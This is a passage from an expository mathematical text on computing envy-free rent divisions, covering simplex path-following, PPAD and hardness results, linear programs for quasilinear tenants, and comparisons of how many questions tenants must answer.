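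With three rooms, an envy-free division may not exist even if the agents' preferences are closed and each agent has prices at which any room would do. Suppose three agents like room 1 at all prices, and each also likes rooms 2 and 3 at a single price vector, different for each agent. Then at any given prices, at least two of the three want only room 1.

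## How can the prices be computed?

The time needed to find suitable prices depends on what the agents can tell us. An agent with general preferences can tell us only which room he prefers at a given full list of prices, so we have to search the price simplex. A quasilinear agent can report one value for each room, and we can then compute exact prices with a few standard calculations.

### Following a path to the right cell

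Frick and colleagues turn their proof for a secretive agent into a search. The proof averages the known agents' maps into a single map λ that sends every face of the price simplex into itself, and the search looks for a cell whose image contains the centre of the simplex. A route of straight segments runs from corner 1 to the midpoint of the side between corners 1 and 2, then to the centre of the triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to the centre of the whole simplex. The search follows the cells whose images meet this route.

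With two rooms, we walk along the line of prices until the image of an interval contains the midpoint. With three rooms, the search goes as follows:

1. Start at corner 1 and move along the side towards corner 2 until the image of an edge contains the midpoint of that side.
2. Enter the small triangle behind that edge. Its image contains the beginning of the segment from the midpoint to the centre. If it also contains the centre, stop.
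3. Otherwise the segment leaves the image through the image of another edge. Cross that edge into the next triangle and continue in the same way.
4. If the path comes back to the side, follow the side to the next edge whose image contains the midpoint, and enter again there.

As in the walk through doors, the path can't visit a triangle twice, so it must end. This assumes that no vertex lands exactly on the segment. If Larry names room 1 and Moe names room 2, the average of their two corners is the midpoint, so we first shift that point slightly along the side.

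The first two coordinates are equal on the segment to the centre, apart from the small shift. The renamed rooms 1 and 2 therefore get equal shares of the answers along the path, and the search ends when room 3's share reaches theirs.

For rent with three rooms, the fourth step never happens, because the cyclic rule for free rooms determines every answer on the boundary in advance. After the renaming, corner 1 has the label 1 and every other vertex on the side to corner 2 has the label 2. The path can therefore enter only through the first edge and cannot leave again.

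With more rooms, the path moves through faces of increasing dimension and may return to lower-dimensional ones. The same search works for the other theorems about a single house. With n + 1 agents of equal weight, it leads to departure-safe prices. For shared rooms, we replace the centre with the point that gives room r the weight cᵣ/n, and when a room is renamed, its capacity moves with it.

### Correct to within a penny

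The search stops at a cell, so the prices are correct only to within the width of that cell, which Frick and colleagues set at one cent. If we divide each side of the price simplex into N equal parts, the usual triangulation has Nⁿ⁻¹ cells. For a rent of 1,000 dollars, that means:

| Rooms | Cells one dollar wide | Cells one cent wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 10 billion |
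| 4 | 1 billion | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 10²⁰ |

The path need not visit all of them, but it can be very long, and every new vertex requires an answer from each known agent.

Prices that are correct "within a penny" may also be far from exact envy-free prices. Each agent would be content with his room if we changed the prices by at most a penny, but different agents may need different changes. *Logarithmic algorithms for fair division problems* (Grebennikov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three tenants who have the same preferences. One price vector is correct to within a tenth of the rent, but the only exact solution is more than half the rent away.

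### PPAD

For two rooms, repeatedly halving the range of prices is much faster than walking. Seventeen halvings narrow a range of 1,000 dollars to one cent. A fast algorithm for larger houses would likewise take time that grows polynomially with the number of digits we want. Nobody knows such an algorithm for general preferences, and there is evidence that none exists.

The evidence comes from a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. The class is defined by a problem about a huge collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. We know one point with an arrow out and none in, so a path starts there. The task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path we know about has to stop somewhere. The arrows are given by two small circuits, which compute the next and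 previous points from a point's name. With names of 100 bits there can be 2¹⁰⁰ points, so following the path may take impractically long.

PPAD consists of the search problems that we can translate efficiently into this one and whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

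Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023) proved in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* that finding exact envy-free rents for miserly agents is in PPAD if a circuit can compute each agent's value for each room using only addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. Each value may depend on all the prices.

Their proof gives another way to see why Su's theorem is true. Each agent has one unit of demand, which he may spread over several rooms. A room can accept at most one unit in total, and its shortage is whatever it lacks. We look for a state with three properties:

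- Agents demand only rooms they like best at the current prices.
- The rooms accept as much of this demand as possible.
- Only rooms with the smallest shortage have a positive price.

Each property is the solution of a linear program, and a fixed-point argument shows that all three can hold at once. Then no room is free. If one were, the miserly agents would demand only free rooms, so every room with a positive price would have a shortage of 1. Since these rooms have the smallest shortage, no demand would be placed in any room, although the free rooms would have space for some. Every price is therefore positive, and all shortages are equal. If they were positive, some demand would be unplaced while every room had space for more. So all the shortages are zero, and Hall's theorem turns the shares into an assignment of whole rooms.

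If the circuits can also multiply and divide variables, the exact prices may be irrational. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with two identical tenants who value room 1 at 2(1 − x)² and room 2 at x² when room 1 costs the fraction x of the rent. The two values are equal only at x = 2 − √2, so for a rent of 1,000 dollars room 1 must cost 585.786… dollars. A computer can only approximate such a price. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues place this general problem in FIXP, a larger class that contains fixed-point problems for circuits of this kind.

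### Hardness

For cakes, *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2009) shows that finding an approximately envy-free division is PPAD-complete when polynomial-time algorithms give the players' choices. It also shows that if we can only ask n players which piece they prefer at given cuts, the best method needs (1/ε)ⁿ⁻² questions for an error of ε, up to a constant factor.

The method that achieves the bound uses parity. We cut the simplex in two and count the doors on the boundary of each half. A half with an odd count contains a fully labelled cell, so we keep that half and cut again. We only have to ask about points on the walls, which have one dimension fewer than the simplex. The method also applies to Su's theorem, because answers about rent become Sperner labels too once we rename the rooms. For three tenants, a rent of 1,000 dollars and an error of one cent, it takes some constant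 times 100,000 questions instead of billions.

In *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Gao, Roghani and colleagues (2024) proved that even finding a cake division that leaves just three agents without envy is PPAD-complete, for any fixed number of agents. This also holds if each agent may receive several separate pieces, as long as the number of pieces is fixed.

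The complexity of rent division is a little less clear. In a footnote to *Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Fair Rent Division*, Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi (2018) state that rent division with Su's preferences is PPAD-complete. They point to the reduction for cakes but do not write out a proof. Five years later, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues knew of no earlier complexity results for this problem. The footnote's claim is plausible because Azrieli and Shmaya's inverted simplex turns cake problems into rent problems, and exact solutions translate back. A full proof would also have to deal with approximate solutions near the edge of the inverted simplex.

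### Utilities that fall with the price

The hardness results allow an agent's choice between two rooms to depend on the price of a third. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues exclude this by assuming that an agent's utility for a room depends only on that room's price. As in their work on a secretive agent, utility falls continuously as the price rises, but here its graph consists of straight segments. A steep drop at 600 dollars, for example, can represent a budget.

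They gave a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any ε > 0, it finds prices and an assignment at which each agent's utility is within a factor of 1 + ε of the utility of his favourite room. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the input length. One version keeps all prices non-negative, and another divides a given total rent but may need negative prices.

The method first rounds the slopes of all the pieces to powers of 1 + ε. It then starts from very high prices, where it can easily find an envy-free solution by replacing the utilities with quasilinear ones. It lowers the prices in stages without creating envy. Each stage solves a linear program to lower the prices as far as the current assignment allows, then finds a new assignment that lets them fall further.

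The exact version of the problem lies in PPAD and also in PLS, a class of problems solvable by repeated local improvement. If it were PPAD-complete, all of PPAD would lie in PLS, which would be surprising. For a fixed number of agents, the method finds exact solutions in polynomial time. These results assume n agents with known utilities. For a secretive agent, the same three researchers have a polynomial-time algorithm only when the other agents have quasilinear utilities.

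### One linear program for every choice

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find the assignments first, then the prices. For each room k that the secretive agent might take, let πₖ be an assignment of the other rooms to the n − 1 known agents that maximizes total value. Finding πₖ is a standard matching problem that fast algorithms can solve.

Now take any prices that work for every choice of the secretive agent. If he takes room k, some assignment gives each known agent one of his preferred rooms, so no agent is worse off in it than in πₖ. Both assignments use the same rooms, so the total rent is the same, and the total value of the new assignment can't be higher than that of πₖ. Nobody can therefore be better off in it either. Each agent likes his room in πₖ just as much, so it is also one of his preferred rooms.

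So we don't need to guess which assignments the prices will support. We look for prices x₁, …, xₙ such that, for every known agent a, every room k and every room r,

v(a, πₖ(a)) − x(πₖ(a)) ≥ v(a, r) − x(r),

where v(a, r) is the value of room r to agent a. These conditions are linear in the prices. Suitable prices exist, so a linear program finds some. The original program minimises the sum of non-negative prices. Adding the same amount to every price then gives the right total rent without changing anyone's choice.

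For the 900-dollar house, A values the rooms at 550, 350 and 100 dollars, and B at 400, 400 and 200. The best assignments are:

| Third agent takes | A gets | B gets | Total value | Value of the other assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room 1 | room 2 | room 3 | 550 | 500 |
| room 2 | room 1 | room 3 | 750 | 500 |
| room 3 | room 1 | room 2 | 950 | 750 |

A must like rooms 1 and 2 equally, and B must like rooms 2 and 3 equally. The linear program is therefore to minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃ subject to

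550 − x₁ = 350 − x₂ ≥ 100 − x₃,

400 − x₂ = 200 − x₃ ≥ 400 − x₁,

and x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0. The solution is 400, 200 and 0, which adds up to 600. We add 100 dollars to each price and get 500, 300 and 100.

The two equations alone fix the differences between the prices, and the same happens in every house. We link each known agent to all the rooms he gets in the n assignments. With a secretive agent, any group of known agents is linked to at least one more room than it has members. If the links fell into two or more separate parts, each part would have more rooms than known agents, so there would be at least two more rooms than known agents in total. There is only one more, so the links connect all the rooms. Once we have the assignments, we can work out the prices by following the ties from room to room, without a linear program.

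### One assignment for each departure

Segal-Halevi asked about computing prices for an extra agent in his first preprint. The argument above answers the question for quasilinear agents, although no published paper seems to state the result.

With n + 1 agents and n rooms, find the best assignment of the rooms to the other n agents for each agent b who might leave. Call it σ_b. At departure-safe prices, the agents who stay can all have preferred rooms. Prices cancel as before, since both assignments fill all n rooms, so everyone also gets a preferred room in σ_b. We then require, for every agent b who might leave, every other agent a and every room r,

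v(a, σ_b(a)) − x(σ_b(a)) ≥ v(a, r) − x(r),

and we set the sum of the prices equal to the rent. Departure-safe prices exist for quasilinear agents if we allow negative ones, so this linear program has a solution. It takes n + 1 matchings and one linear program, all in polynomial time.

In the 1,200-dollar house with four applicants for three rooms, the best assignments are:

| Who leaves | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Total value |
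|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D | 1,400 |
| B | A | C | D | 1,450 |
| C | A | B | D | 1,450 |
| D | A | B | C | 1,400 |

B gets room 1 or room 2, which he values at 550 and 450 dollars, so room 1 must cost 100 dollars more than room 2. C gets room 2 or room 3, valued at 450 and 350 dollars, so room 2 must cost 100 dollars more than room 3. The prices total 1,200 dollars, so rooms 1, 2 and 3 cost 500, 400 and 300 dollars.

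Neither program leaves any choice of prices once we fix the total. When all n tenants of an n-room house are known, there is often a range of envy-free rents, and recent work studies how to choose among them. An algorithm in *Fair Rent Division* finds envy-free rents within the agents' budgets that make the worst-off agent as well off as possible. It then keeps some rents fixed and adjusts the others to minimize the gap between the highest and lowest utility.

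### Shared rooms and several houses

For quasilinear agents who share rooms, we replace a room for c people with c places of the same value and use the same programs. Places in the same room are interchangeable, so we need only one matching for each room that the secretive agent might choose. In the 1,200-dollar house with a double and a single, the known tenant who would pay 250 dollars more for the single gets a different room in each of the two matchings, so the prices are the same as before.

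For general preferences, it is better not to make copies. If 100 students share two halls for 1,000 dollars, we only have to repeatedly halve the range of one price, and each student chooses a hall 17 times.

Prices are harder to compute for several houses, unless each agent's value for a set of rooms is the sum of their values for the individual rooms. If n quasilinear agents put a separate value on every pair of rooms in two houses, even deciding whether envy-free prices exist is NP-hard, as the following argument shows.

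A fast test for whether envy-free prices exist would also solve three-dimensional matching, a well-known NP-complete problem. To see why, let each agent value some pairs at 1 and the rest at 0. Three-dimensional matching asks whether everyone can get a pair worth 1, with no room used twice. We can quickly check with a linear program whether this would be possible if agents could hold fractions of several pairs. If not, it is also impossible with whole pairs. If so, envy-free prices exist exactly when it is possible with whole pairs too. When it is, we can charge the same for every room. Conversely, prices cancel for fractions just as they do for whole rooms, so an envy-free assignment must have at least the total value n that the fractions achieve, which means every agent gets a pair worth 1.

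This does not settle the problem with 2n − 1 applicants, because prices for some n of them always exist. We can find them by using a linear program to check every choice of n applicants and every way to give them the rooms. There are 12 cases for houses with two rooms and 360 for houses with three, but about 10¹⁸ for houses with ten. No polynomial-time algorithm seems to be known. For general preferences, the walk from face to face also works in the product of the price simplices, since it only requires a map that sends every face into itself.

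### What people have to answer

Some cases fall between asking tenants for their favourite rooms at thousands of price vectors and asking them for a complete list of values. Grebennikov and colleagues consider tenants who each have a highest acceptable price for every room, regardless of what the other rooms cost. Each tenant's limits add up to at least the total rent, so he always accepts some room.

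We show such a tenant equal prices and ask him to name a room he accepts. If he names room 1, he would also take it for less, so we only look further at prices where room 1 costs at least as much. These prices form a smaller simplex of the same shape, and we ask again at its centre. Each answer multiplies the simplex's side lengths by (n − 1)/n, so we soon reach prices at which he would accept any room, up to the permitted error.

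After n − 1 tenants have done this, one of their price vectors suits everyone, whichever room the last tenant takes. The proof is by induction. There are more rooms than price vectors, so some tenant, say Larry, has the highest price for at least two rooms, say 1 and 2. With Larry and room 1 set aside, induction gives a price vector for the other known tenants and the other rooms. If the last tenant does not want room 1, Larry takes it. If the last tenant takes room 1, Larry takes room 2, and the others divide the remaining rooms as if the last tenant had taken room 2. In both cases Larry pays no more than his own price for the room.

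These tenants accept their rooms, but they may still envy each other if they care how far a price falls below their limit. In the 900-dollar house, A would be indifferent among the rooms at about 517, 317 and 67 dollars, and B at 367, 367 and 167. If we use A's prices and the third agent takes room 3, B gets room 2 for 50 dollars less than his limit. But room 3 costs 100 dollars less than his limit for that room, so he would prefer room 3.

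For three rooms, a rent of 1,000 dollars and an error of one cent, the methods compare as follows:

| Preferences | What we ask | How much | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | A favourite room at given prices | A constant times 100,000 questions | One cent |
| Convex | Whether a room is acceptable at given prices | At most 1,836 questions | One cent |
| A price limit for each room | An acceptable room at given prices | 29 questions to each of two tenants | One cent |
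| Quasilinear | A value for each room | Three numbers from each known tenant | Exact |

Grebennikov and colleagues established the convex case for three miserly tenants. In this case, a tenant who accepts a room at two price vectors also accepts it at every mixture of the two.

The easiest information to collect is a list of how much each tenant values each room, which is what the website Spliddit asks for. By June 2018 people had used it more than thirty thousand times to divide rent. But such a list cannot describe a tenant whose choice between two rooms depends on the price of a third, and tenants can misreport their values. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no general method that collects a fixed total and always chooses an efficient assignment can make honesty everyone's best strategy.
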